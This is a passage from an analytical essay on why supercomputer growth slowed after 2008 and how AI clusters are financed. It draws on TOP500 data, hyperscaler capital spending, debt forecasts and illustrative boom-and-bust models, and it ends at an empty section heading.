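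Prickett Morgan supports his claim with a chart of performance, which cannot separate the effect of budgets from that of the end of Dennard scaling. AI clusters are better evidence for it, because they show that anyone with enough money can build far larger machines from today's chips. He is right that more money would put supercomputers back on the old trend, but a lack of money does not explain why they left it, since they had stayed on it until 2008 with much smaller budgets. Supercomputer growth slowed because Dennard scaling ended, and AI clusters avoided the same slowdown because their owners spent more.

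### Other explanations

The first break came at about the time the financial crisis began, and growth stayed slower long after the economy had recovered. Some observers at first blamed the crisis, during which governments and companies cut their spending, but growth should return to its old rate after a recession. It is harder to rule out that the crisis permanently lowered the rate at which companies increased their computing budgets, because a list without prices would not show this.

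The slowdown could also reflect machines missing from the TOP500, since submission is voluntary. The largest AI clusters are mostly absent. Of the top ten systems in November 2026, only Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, belongs to a hyperscaler. The absence of these clusters makes the list a poor guide to the world's total computing power, but it has little bearing on whether publicly funded machines slowed down. Such clusters did not exist in 2008, so the list did not include them then either.

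Companies have also inflated the list's total. In June 2019, 237 of the 500 systems belonged to internet companies, cloud providers and similar businesses. The Next Platform complained that many of these systems did no scientific work and that their owners had submitted them only to improve their countries' rankings. The slowdown in scientific computing was therefore probably worse than it looked.

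The missing Chinese systems are a more serious gap. In November 2019 China had 227 systems on the list, according to CDRinfo. It then largely stopped taking part, and by November 2026 it had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Prickett Morgan knows of two Chinese exascale machines that never appeared on the list, OceanLight at about 1.5 exaflops and Tianhe-3A at 2.05, and suspects there are more.

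At their full theoretical speed, OceanLight and Tianhe-3A would add 18% to the list's current total. Slowing from 1.91-fold to 1.55-fold annual growth makes a bigger difference than that in a single year, so these two machines cannot account for the slowdown. China was also still submitting its largest systems in 2008 and 2013, when growth slowed. Its later withdrawal makes the figures since 2019 less reliable, especially at the bottom of the list, where the loss of about 200 systems made it easier for slower ones to stay.

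There is also little sign that scientists had lost interest in larger machines. Feldman, who found "no definitive cause" for the slowdown, thought demand from researchers and companies was intact, and the long queues for time on Frontier and Aurora suggest it still is. A shift of money and hardware from scientific computing to AI is a better explanation for the 2020s than for the two earlier breaks.

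### The list of November 2026

The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest since the list began (TOP500, 2026). Until 2012, each list usually had about 190. The top ten machines were the same as in June.

ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the list's total performance rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. The largest newcomer, a machine at South Korea's national institute for scientific computing, reached 0.34 exaflops, equal to about 40% of that increase. The performance needed for a place on the list rose by 7.3%, to 2.86 petaflops.

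Since June 2019, the combined performance of the TOP500 supercomputers has grown by about 41% a year, while the performance needed to enter the list has grown by about 15%. China's withdrawal explains some of the slower growth in the entry threshold. Most of the strength at the top of the list comes from five exascale machines, which now supply 38% of the combined performance. Governments paid for all five, and the money for the American ones came from the budget increases that followed the decision to pursue exascale computing.

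According to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026), the organisers of the Top500 list connect its state with a shift in supercomputing towards AI "factories", data centres that train and run AI models. Shilov (2026) makes the link more directly in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, reporting that AI data centres are absorbing new hardware while traditional supercomputers become a lower priority.

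Laboratories already have to compete with AI companies for chips, so the slowdown in public supercomputers may come from other buyers' spending as well as from the physics of transistors.

One list is weak evidence that budgets explain the slowdown, because the number of new systems also depends on when laboratories buy machines. In November 2024, American laboratories were installing a new generation of machines, and that month's new systems added almost three times as much capacity as the 45 that The Next Platform (2025) counted in November 2025. Discovery, Oak Ridge's next large machine, has not yet arrived. If the number of new systems recovers when the laboratories replace their computers, much of the 2026 low will have been due to timing.

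### LineShine

China returned to first place in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen that had not appeared on any earlier list. It reached 2.198 exaflops, 21.5% more than El Capitan, using Chinese processors with 304 cores each and no graphics chips. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) puts its power use at about 42 megawatts, compared with roughly 30 for El Capitan. Prickett Morgan argues that China lacks the most efficient chips but has the money and electricity to build a larger machine instead.

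Nobody has published what LineShine cost. Dongarra's report describes its processors, network and software in detail but gives no price. The closest figure comes from a plan made in or before 2018, when the Shenzhen centre expected to spend about 3 billion yuan ($470 million at the time) on a computer ten times as fast as China's Sunway TaihuLight, then the world's fastest. LineShine is almost 24 times as fast as TaihuLight, and developing its processors may have been expensive in itself, so the final cost could be much higher.

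It is clearer who backed the project. The Shenzhen government's *建设工程规划许可证* (2023), a planning permit for the centre's expansion, lists the city's science and technology commission as the user of the land. The permit covers three buildings with a total floor area of almost 117,000 square metres. The price of the computer alone would leave out the large cost of these buildings.

LineShine is therefore evidence against any fixed limit on what a government can pay for, but much weaker evidence that public machines can return to their old rate of growth. TaihuLight entered the list in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, so the speed of China's fastest listed machine has grown by about 37% a year over the decade since. That is close to the slower trend among the world's fastest machines, whose speed doubles every 2.3 years. The Shenzhen centre opened in 2011 with a machine called Nebulae and first switched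 on LineShine in December 2025. If it bought nothing of similar rank in between, LineShine looks like an extreme case of the saving up that Strohmaier described.

### How much of the premise survives

The claim that public budgets rise slowly holds up, allowing for occasional jumps when a government decides it wants a particular machine, but a budget ceiling does not explain why supercomputers slowed down. There is no evidence of a new limit on public spending in 2008 or 2013, and the machines that depended most on public money were the last to slow.

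It is more accurate to say that public budgets have risen too slowly to make up for the slower progress of chips. AI clusters depend on the same chip industry, so their growth could slow in the same way even if their owners did not cut spending. If the owners merely stopped increasing it, the largest clusters would grow only as fast as computing per dollar improves, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at about 30% a year.

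## Where the money for AI clusters comes from

AI clusters avoided the slowdown in supercomputers because their owners spent more each year. The premise that companies pay for them from corporate funds, which depend on revenue and expected revenue, therefore carries much of the argument. People often shorten it to "AI is funded by revenue", which runs together different sources of money:

- cash from older businesses, such as advertising, software and ordinary cloud computing
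- revenue from AI products, such as chatbot subscriptions
- money from lenders and investors who expect AI revenue later

If AI products sold badly, people would still click on advertisements and the cash from them would keep arriving. New loans might not.

### How much the companies spend

The market research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Five of the companies are the American hyperscalers, and the other four are China's Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.

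The investment company Vanguard publishes a longer series in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, with analysts' average forecasts for the later years.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex, billions of dollars | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% |
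| 2026 | 777 | +87% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 1,100 | about +40% |
| 2028–2030 (forecast) | 1,100 to 1,200 a year | roughly flat |

If the forecasts are right, spending-led growth in the industry as a whole will end around 2028. The companies would still add more than a trillion dollars of equipment each year, so their total computing power would keep rising, but more slowly.

Forecasts for this industry have mostly been too low, though. TrendForce expected 2026 capex to grow by 61%, then raised its forecast to 79% in May (*North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026), 98% in August and 106% in October. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, notes that each new wave of more capable models has pushed back the expected peak.

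Some of the extra spending buys no extra computing. TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% because servers will cost more, shortages are raising component prices, and some suppliers now want payment in advance, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：预计2026年全球CSP资本支出总额逾9570亿美元 明年续增60%* (2026). TrendForce expects the number of AI servers shipped in 2027 to rise by about 36% and their total value to rise by more than 90%, from $479 billion to almost $920 billion. The average AI server would then cost about 40% more, partly because the new ones are more powerful.

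Memory chips account for much of the price increase. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce expects contract prices for server memory to rise by about 270% during 2026, and estimates that memory will take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The 68% figure is hard to believe. Memory would then take over $1 trillion of the $1.5 trillion in capex that TrendForce forecasts for 2027. The firm's October forecast implies that all servers sold worldwide that year will be worth about $1.1 trillion, so almost nothing would be left for the AI chips inside them.

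TrendForce reports that Microsoft raised its capital spending forecast to $190 billion, about 130% more than the year before, and that roughly $25 billion of this reflects higher component prices. On those figures, higher prices account for a little under a quarter of the increase.

### One dollar from subscriber to chip maker

Chatbot subscribers pay AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These two labs rent most of their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was reportedly on track to reach $6 billion a quarter, while its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year, or about $11 billion a quarter. At those rates, a little over half of its revenue would go to the companies that own the machines.

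The cloud company spends part of those 50 cents on electricity, staff and repairs. The rest becomes operating cash flow, which the company can use to buy more chips. Most of the money spent on chips goes to Nvidia, although Amazon and Google also design AI chips. Amazon's chip, Trainium, brings in several billion dollars a year, which S&P Global (2026) attributes largely to Anthropic's commitment to use 500,000 Trainium chips. Chip designers pay the factories that make their processors and memory.

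Outside money enters at several points along this route. A lab that spends more than it earns sells shares to investors. If a cloud company wants more chips than its cash flow can buy, it issues bonds or shares, or rents a data centre that somebody else has financed. When component suppliers demand advance payment, the cloud companies also help to finance them.

Some of the labs' investors are also their suppliers. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and rent computing to it. If a cloud company invests a dollar in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's computing, the company records a dollar of revenue that no subscriber has paid. A cloud company's revenue from AI labs is therefore weaker evidence of demand than revenue from the people and businesses that use the labs' products.

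Another reason for outside money is that the cloud company has to pay for its chips before it can rent them out, and it earns the money back over several years. This year's subscriptions help to pay for chips that are already running, so the money for new chips has to come from elsewhere.

### Why fast growth needs outside money

In an invented example, $100 of equipment brings in $30 a year after running costs for five years, starting the year after purchase. The owner gets back $150, a return of about 15% a year. The table shows how much of each year's purchases the owner could pay for with income from earlier purchases.

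| Yearly growth in purchases | Share of purchases that earlier equipment pays for |
|---|---|
| 0% | 150% |
| 15% | about 100% |
| 60% | 45% |
| 100% | 29% |

A business can generally fund its own growth only while its capital spending grows no faster than its rate of return. The nine companies' capital spending is growing by 106% in 2026, and hardly any business earns a return that high. Even if every cluster were a good investment, AI revenue could not pay for the current build-out, and the companies would have to get most of the money from their older businesses or from outside sources.

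For the same reason, negative free cash flow shows only that a company is spending more cash than it brings in, not that it is investing badly. The spending makes sense if the income arrives later.

### How far the older businesses can stretch

Until recently the older businesses had plenty of spare cash. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that in 2021 the cash of the large American companies in the S&P 500 was 3.3 times their capital spending, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. The ratio has fallen since, partly because of spending on AI.

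The five American hyperscalers will spend about $750 billion on capex in 2026, or 38% of their revenue, according to S&P figures in The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). That implies combined revenue of nearly $2 trillion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, Epoch AI reports. That is three times what OpenAI spent in 2025, but only about 2.5% of the hyperscalers' revenue. Most of that revenue still comes from advertising, shopping, software and ordinary cloud services.

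However, the boundary between old and new businesses is not sharp. Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users. If better choices lead to more clicks, the chips earn money that Meta reports as advertising revenue. That revenue probably already includes some of the return on AI.

Epoch AI compares the five companies' operating cash flow with their capex, using their filings with the US securities regulator, and concludes that free cash flow will reach zero or turn negative if capex keeps growing on trend. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that by September 2026 a London research firm expected capex to take nearly all of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow that year. IEEE ComSoc (2025) noted that the companies' spending, including dividends and share buybacks, was already above their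 projected cash flow in December 2025.

S&P Global's data division, Market Intelligence, reported on 2 December 2026 that analysts now expect the five companies to spend $5.8 trillion between 2026 and 2030, up from the $5.3 trillion they expected in August. Analysts also expect capex to exceed operating cash flow over fiscal years 2026 to 2028, which would make free cash flow negative. 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026) summarizes these findings.

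Companies have to cover the difference with savings or outside funding. The difference appears in forecasts of net debt, which is what a company owes minus the cash it holds.

| Expected net debt of the five companies | August 2026 forecast | November 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | $231 billion | $311 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $141 billion | $285 billion |

In August, analysts expected the companies to reduce their net debt by $90 billion in fiscal 2028. Three months later, they expected a reduction of only $26 billion. Even the smaller reduction is puzzling if capital spending still takes up all the cash from operations. Analysts may expect the companies to sell new shares, or the reduction may be an artefact of averaging, because not every analyst forecasts every figure.

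A debt of $285 billion is not large for companies of this size, at about 14% of their 2026 revenue. *The Price of Intelligence* concluded in late summer that the build-out did not yet have the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. It named the main risk as a move from cash to debt before returns have justified the spending. The December forecasts suggest that this move has begun.

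### Bonds, leases and separate companies

The simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow is to issue bonds, which it must repay even if the new data centre earns nothing. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt directly in the first quarter of 2026, up from $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK. A company can also sell new shares. It never has to repay that money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by early June the five largest companies had raised $255 billion from bonds and shares together, more than twice their total for 2025.

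Leasing lets a hyperscaler spread the cost of a data centre over time. A developer pays for the building, and the hyperscaler commits to paying rent for a number of years. Under American accounting rules, a lease usually appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when the tenant can begin using the building. A hyperscaler can therefore have committed to years of rent that do not yet count among its debts.

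In a more complicated arrangement, investors set up a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, to own one data centre. Suppose the building and its equipment cost $10 billion. The investors put in $2 billion, and the company borrows the other $8 billion. A hyperscaler rents the site for four years, with the right to renew, and the company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

The lenders will worry that the hyperscaler might leave after four years. To reassure them, the hyperscaler can give a residual value guarantee, a promise that the site will still be worth, say, $7 billion at that point. If the site then sells for only $4 billion, the hyperscaler has to pay the $3 billion difference. The hyperscaler therefore carries much of the risk that AI computing will lose its value, even though it may have recorded neither $10 billion of capex nor $8 billion of debt.

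Figures for hyperscaler capex and net debt can understate both what AI clusters cost and what the companies owe. Special purpose vehicles, joint ventures and residual value guarantees are among the structures that make the companies' credit harder to judge, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). In October, S&P estimated that the largest technology companies probably had more AI-linked liabilities than were then known, although its lead analyst saw no need to change their credit ratings (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*).

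Credit ratings put a soft limit on this borrowing. S&P compares a company's debts and similar commitments with its EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. 鲍 reports in *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* that Microsoft could owe only about 1 times its EBITDA before putting its rating at risk, while Oracle could owe 4.5 times. Oracle's limit is higher because its rating is much lower, one step above junk.

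A company that reaches its rating limit can still borrow, though at a higher interest rate and from more cautious lenders, whereas an agency cannot legally spend more than its procurement ceiling.

### The Colossus rental

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's original Colossus site, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year.

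xAI had to raise the money for the machine before it had a tenant, from investors and lenders who were betting on xAI's own AI business. The rent gives them a different source of repayment. Pilz and colleagues estimated the hardware in Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, so at the maximum rate the rent would exceed that sum in less than six months. That comparison flatters the deal, because xAI has since enlarged the machine and the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, the buildings and presumably the electricity.

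Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price. If the $15 billion rent covered only the original site, it would come to about $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent. The true figure is lower because the rent also covers a share of Colossus 2. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% that year because customers wanted more computing than the cloud companies could supply.

Anthropic rents Colossus from xAI. The rent counts as a running cost, so capex totals include the machine only once, as xAI's purchase. Investors financed that purchase, and Anthropic pays the rent partly with customers' money and partly with money from other investors. Colossus is therefore revenue-funded only to the extent that Anthropic's customers cover the rent.

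A company that doesn't need its cluster can rent it to the highest bidder, at least while computing is scarce, but Oak Ridge earns nothing extra when more researchers want to use Frontier.

### A fleet and a single machine

The hyperscalers' $957 billion of capex pays for hundreds of data centres in many countries, together with their land, power equipment and ordinary servers. The comparable government figure would be total spending on all government computing centres. El Capitan, at $600 million, is only one machine, so the 1,600-to-one ratio between the two figures doesn't measure how much more companies spend than governments. Colossus is a fairer comparison for El Capitan, and its estimated cost in March 2025 was about 12 times as high.

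IEEE ComSoc estimated that about 75% of the five American companies' planned capital spending for 2026, or $450 billion of $600 billion, would go to AI. The other $150 billion would go to traditional cloud computing.

AI computing capacity serves many purposes. OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The leading developers also use much of their capacity to answer users' requests rather than to train new models.

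The largest AI sites have recently grown faster than the industry as a whole. A site can do this only by taking a larger share of the industry's chips, so it cannot outgrow the industry indefinitely.

Glenn Lockwood, who worked on AI training clusters at Microsoft before joining the data storage company VAST, argued in May 2026 that the largest machines had already lost their main purpose (Lockwood 2026, *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*). After the success of GPT-4 in 2023, Microsoft built a much larger machine to train GPT-4's successor. OpenAI released the resulting model in February 2025 and withdrew it within months. At launch it cost 15 times as much to use as OpenAI's mainstream model, so Lockwood infers that it needed about 15 times as many chips to answer a request.

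OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, was far more successful. Lockwood thinks OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine, but his evidence is indirect. The two models came out close together, and Microsoft had mentioned only one giant cluster. In a couple of dozen training runs he examined, other developers tended to train medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days.

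A giant cluster still saves time. A training run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000 and uses roughly the same number of chip-hours. Developers learn sooner whether a model has failed, and engineers do not have to monitor the run day and night for weeks. But one giant cluster is harder to build and operate than several smaller ones.

Lockwood attributes the new giant clusters mostly to sunk costs. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2023, when greater scale still seemed certain to bring better results, and construction takes years. This explanation fits Fairwater better than Colossus 2, which xAI was still enlarging in 2026, a year after OpenAI's disappointing model. Demand from users and the chance to rent out capacity better explain that expansion. Lockwood's sample of training runs is also small, and the leading labs may work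 differently.

If he is right, the largest AI cluster could stop growing while capital spending continues to rise. Companies would put the money into many medium-sized clusters, which they could fill with paying users or rent to one another. Usefulness rather than money would then limit the size of a single cluster, and total spending would depend on how much AI people want to use.

### What the lenders are counting on

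S&P Global Ratings, which grades companies' debt, expects the five American hyperscalers and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. It does not expect their free cash flow to recover until 2029. In its models, it generally assumes that revenue will begin to grow faster and capex more slowly in 2028.

The companies have published little that would let an outsider check this. According to 鲍, S&P found that none of the six discloses its return on AI investment. Its analysts therefore start by assuming that companies of this size probably know what they are doing and that the investments will eventually pay off. The companies' long records of profit make that a reasonable guess, but it is still a guess, and bondholders are relying on it when they lend.

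After the companies reported their results in October, analysts raised their capex forecasts for fiscal 2026 to 2028 by $189 billion but their forecasts of operating cash flow by only $102 billion, according to 金融界. The extra cash flow would cover 54% of the extra spending. The companies would have to take the rest from their savings or raise it from lenders and shareholders.

Even the 54% is less certain than it seems, because it includes future payments from AI labs that depend on investors. Revenue that the hyperscalers already earn still backs a large part of the spending on AI clusters, but a growing part depends on revenue that they and their lenders only expect.

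## What "longer-lasting" and "more fragile" mean for spending

Spending on AI clusters relies increasingly on lenders' expectations, but it could still last, because one kind of spending can be both longer-lasting and more fragile than another. Spending can grow for ten years and then halve in one, or rise slowly for decades without ever falling much.

Ecologists ran into a similar confusion. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) separated whether a species survives from how constant its numbers are. A species can survive for a very long time even though its numbers swing widely.

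### Three measures

Three numbers describe a spending boom and what follows it:

- **Duration** is the number of years for which spending keeps growing.
- **Depth** is how far annual spending falls below its peak once growth has ended.
- **Recovery time** is the number of years from the peak until spending regains it.

Equally deep crises can take very different lengths of time to recover from. *Recovery from Financial Crises* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2014) lists the fall in income per person and the years to recovery for 100 banking crises. In the 1860s, France and Italy each had a crisis in which income per person fell by 8.8%. France regained its earlier peak after 5 years and Italy after 14.

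Comparing how long spending can keep growing requires a minimum growth rate. Government spending on the leading supercomputer has risen slowly since the 1970s, so without a minimum, supercomputers would have a much longer record of growth than AI clusters. Conclusion A, that spending on AI clusters can keep growing for longer, is only interesting if it concerns fast growth, say 20% a year or more after inflation. Even the threefold increase from Summit to El Capitan was only 18% a year, while the cost of the leading AI machines nearly doubled every year. By that standard, AI clusters have already sustained growth for longer, and the open question is how many more years they can add.

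How far spending falls depends on what one counts. An agency may pay for a machine in one year and buy nothing for the next four without its funding having collapsed, so its spending has to be averaged over the whole replacement cycle. A single project can also lose all its funding, as the Edinburgh computer did for a time, while the overall budget barely changes. Conclusion B, that spending on AI clusters can fall further, is about whole programmes and companies.

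### An agency with $1 billion a year

The figures in this example are illustrative, though the budget is close to that of the US Department of Energy's civilian computing programme.

A programme receives $1 billion this year, and its budget rises by 3% a year. It buys a machine for $600 million, 60% of this year's budget, and replaces it after five years. By then the annual budget is $1.159 billion. At the same share, the next machine costs about $696 million.

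Now suppose the programme tries to keep up with the leading AI machines, whose cost Pilz and colleagues found to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year. Five years of such growth multiplies the price by almost 25:

$600 million × 1.9⁵ ≈ $14.9 billion

Over those five years the programme receives $5.47 billion. Even if it saved all of that and paid nothing for staff or electricity, the machine would cost 2.7 times the money available. The programme would fall behind after only one year, when a leading machine would cost $1.14 billion and the programme's whole budget would be $1.03 billion.

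If computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the $696 million machine is still about 4.3 times as powerful as its predecessor. Improvement at that pace used to be enough to lead. Pilz and colleagues list Summit as the leading AI machine in both June 2019 and June 2020, and Frontier in both June 2022 and June 2023.

This programme never grows fast, so its duration is zero by the 20% test. Its falls are likely to be shallow, but it recovers from them slowly. If the legislature cut the budget by 10% and then went back to raising it by 3% a year, spending would take five years to regain its peak.

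### A company that spends more than it earns

In a second illustrative example, a company has capital spending of 1,000 and operating cash flow of 900, in any unit of money. Spending grows by 60% a year and cash flow by 20%. Lenders and shareholders supply the difference between spending and cash flow.

| | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Outside money | Share met from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
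| This year | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Year 1 | 1,600 | 1,080 | 520 | 33% |
| Year 2 | 2,560 | 1,296 | 1,264 | 49% |

If outside money stops in year 2, the company can spend only the 1,296 that its business brings in. That is 19% less than the 1,600 it spent in year 1, even though its cash flow has grown another 20%. It is also 49% less than the 2,560 it had planned to spend, and a supplier that built a factory to meet that plan would face the 49% shortfall.

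The growth rates are close to real ones. Epoch AI fitted trends to the five American hyperscalers' accounts from mid-2023 to early 2026 and found capital spending growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. The starting point is realistic too. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion at Meta and plus $18.6 billion at Microsoft, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The combined shortfall of $26 billion is about 12% of the four companies' capital spending that quarter, which was just over $210 billion according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

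The timing of the halt matters most in this example. The next table keeps the same growth rates and changes only the year outside money stops. It assumes the money never comes back and the company then spends all its operating cash flow.

| Outside money stops in | Spending the year before | Spending that year | Change | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% | no fall |
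| Year 2 | 1,600 | 1,296 | −19% | 3 years |
| Year 3 | 2,560 | 1,555 | −39% | 4 years |
| Year 4 | 4,096 | 1,866 | −54% | 6 years |

Every extra year of borrowing makes the boom last longer and the fall deeper, so conclusions A and B are compatible and, in this example, have the same cause. If the four real companies are, on average, roughly where the example starts, a halt in late 2026 would have ended their fast growth without much of a fall. Two more years on the same trend would make a halt far more damaging. The companies differ widely, though. Oracle and xAI already depend on outside money much more than Microsoft does.

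Company spending recovers faster than agency spending, even though it is more fragile. The company regains its peak three years after the start of a 19% fall, while the agency takes five years to recover from a 10% cut, because the company's cash flow grows much faster than the agency's budget.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, also finds that larger AI booms end in deeper busts. In its model, firms invest too much as they race for a few dominant positions. When revenue disappoints, they have to sell specialised hardware cheaply, and firms with more debt lose more. The worked example produces the same pattern just from spending that grows faster than cash flow, without mistakes or fire sales.

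The economist Hyman Minsky's *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992) gives a general version of this idea, in which long periods of prosperity shift an economy from stable to unstable forms of finance. A "hedge" borrower can make all its contractual payments from its cash flow. A "speculative" borrower can pay the interest but has to borrow again to repay the loan, and a "Ponzi" borrower cannot even pay the interest.

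The company in the example is a hedge borrower if 1,296 covers its debt payments. It has to buy fewer chips, but it does not go bankrupt. If it keeps borrowing until year 4, however, it will have raised about 4,400 before the money stops. If all of that is debt at 6% interest, the company owes about 265 a year in interest, or 14% of its cash flow, before it repays any principal. Spending on chips would then fall by even more than 54%.

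### A growing business is not enough

American telecommunications companies had a boom of this kind in the late 1990s. Industry officials were saying that the internet doubled in size every 90 days, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank. That is roughly 17-fold growth a year. Internet traffic was actually about doubling each year, which was too little for all the companies that had built networks.

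The Economic Policy Institute reports that capital spending by local telephone carriers fell by about 50% from its peak in 2000. Noam (2006) writes that the industry stabilised in 2004 and then recovered somewhat, but not to the level of the bubble years. So spending had not regained its peak several years later, although internet use had kept growing.

The carriers' spending fell about as far as in the worst row of the table, but it recovered more slowly than you would expect from the table. The example assumes that operating cash flow keeps growing by 20% a year whatever happens to investment. *After the telecommunications bubble*, an OECD study, describes companies in severe financial difficulty that had to restructure and renegotiate their debts. Such companies cannot put all their cash into new equipment.

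### An end to growth and a fall in spending

In the row where outside money stops in year 1, fast growth ends but spending does not fall. Slower growth and a fall in spending have very different effects on computing power, though people often treat them as the same event.

Computing per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so the company buys less computing than the year before only if its spending falls by more than 23% (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77). In the example, spending falls by 19%, so the company would buy about 5% more computing in year 2 than in year 1. Component prices could change this result in either direction. They have risen sharply during the boom and would probably drop if the largest buyers pulled back.

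Machines the company has already installed also keep running. Suppose its spending had grown by 60% a year for some time and equipment lasts five years. The equipment in use at the end of year 1 cost 3,860. A year later, after the fall in spending, the equipment in use had cost 4,912, which is 27% more, because the retired machines dated from a year when the company spent much less. If the company failed, its creditors could sell the machines to someone who would run them.

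A fall in spending first hurts those who sell chips, build data centres or lend money for them. The total supply of computing power would start to shrink only if spending stayed low for several years.

### What the examples leave out

Companies can draw on cash reserves when outside money stops. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta had over $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative. If the company in the example had reserves of 500, it could spend 1,796 in year 2 after the outside money stops, 12% more than the year before. Its spending would still fall, but a year later than without reserves and by a smaller amount, 13%.

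The example also assumes that all outside money stops at once, but a company that cannot borrow may still be able to sell shares. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) warned in January that share sales might be neither timely nor cheap, because AI companies' valuations are volatile. Alphabet later raised $85 billion this way, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Still, a company could lose access to both loans and share sales at the same time, since bad news about AI revenue would put off both lenders and shareholders.

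The example also leaves out debt-like commitments outside the balance sheet, which BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls "shadow borrowing". This makes the company look safer than it is. With these commitments included, the share funded from outside would start above 10%.

For the agency, the main omission is the emergency appropriation. A legislature that wanted the $14.9 billion machine badly enough could grant the missing $14.2 billion in one vote, but the programme would need another such vote, for a much larger sum, five years later.

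### Evidence for and against each conclusion

Conclusion A gains support if spending on AI clusters keeps growing by 20% or more a year while the share paid for with outside funding shrinks, because revenue would then be catching up with spending. If spending grows only because that share keeps rising, the boom lasts longer but spending eventually falls further. Fast growth that ends within a year or two would be evidence against A, and this would happen if analysts are right that hyperscaler spending will be roughly flat from 2028.

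The clearest support for conclusion B would be a year in which lenders pull back and the companies' capital spending drops by a fifth or more. By comparison, the Department of Energy's computing programme shrank by only 3% between 2023 and 2025. Conclusion B would be weakened if lenders pulled back and the companies still kept their spending close to its peak by using reserves and cash flow.

Fitzgerald reports that the four companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier. Because the boom is still going on, this growth is evidence about duration but not depth. Negative free cash flow is not conclusive about either, and even a cut in planned spending can mislead. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion in October because other companies had delivered computing capacity late.

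Share prices are an early sign of whether outside money is getting scarcer. After the October results, Alphabet's shares fell by 12.6%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public, although its cloud revenue had doubled in a year. An EU fine, weak advertising sales and investment losses also hurt its results, so AI spending was not the only reason for the drop. Meta's shares fell by 7% after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Neither company cut its spending plans for the year in response. This counts only slightly against B, because both could still raise money if they needed it.

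If spending falls while operating cash flow is still rising, the cause is probably lenders and shareholders. If cash flow falls first, the decline started with customers.

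## The argument that revenue lets spending grow for longer

Conclusion A is that spending on AI clusters can keep growing fast for longer than spending on supercomputers could. The case for it has four premises:

1. Larger clusters make better AI products.
2. Better products bring in more revenue.
3. Revenue, and the prospect of more revenue, pays for the next cluster.
4. No legislature sets the total.

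If all four hold, each cluster helps raise the limit on the next one. Pilz and colleagues describe this reinforcing cycle and trace it to the early 2020s, when companies began to train models for commercial use, such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 and the programming assistant Copilot. They think chip production and hardware costs can stay on trend until 2030 if AI delivers enough economic value, and they expect electric power to be the main constraint.

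### Larger clusters and better products

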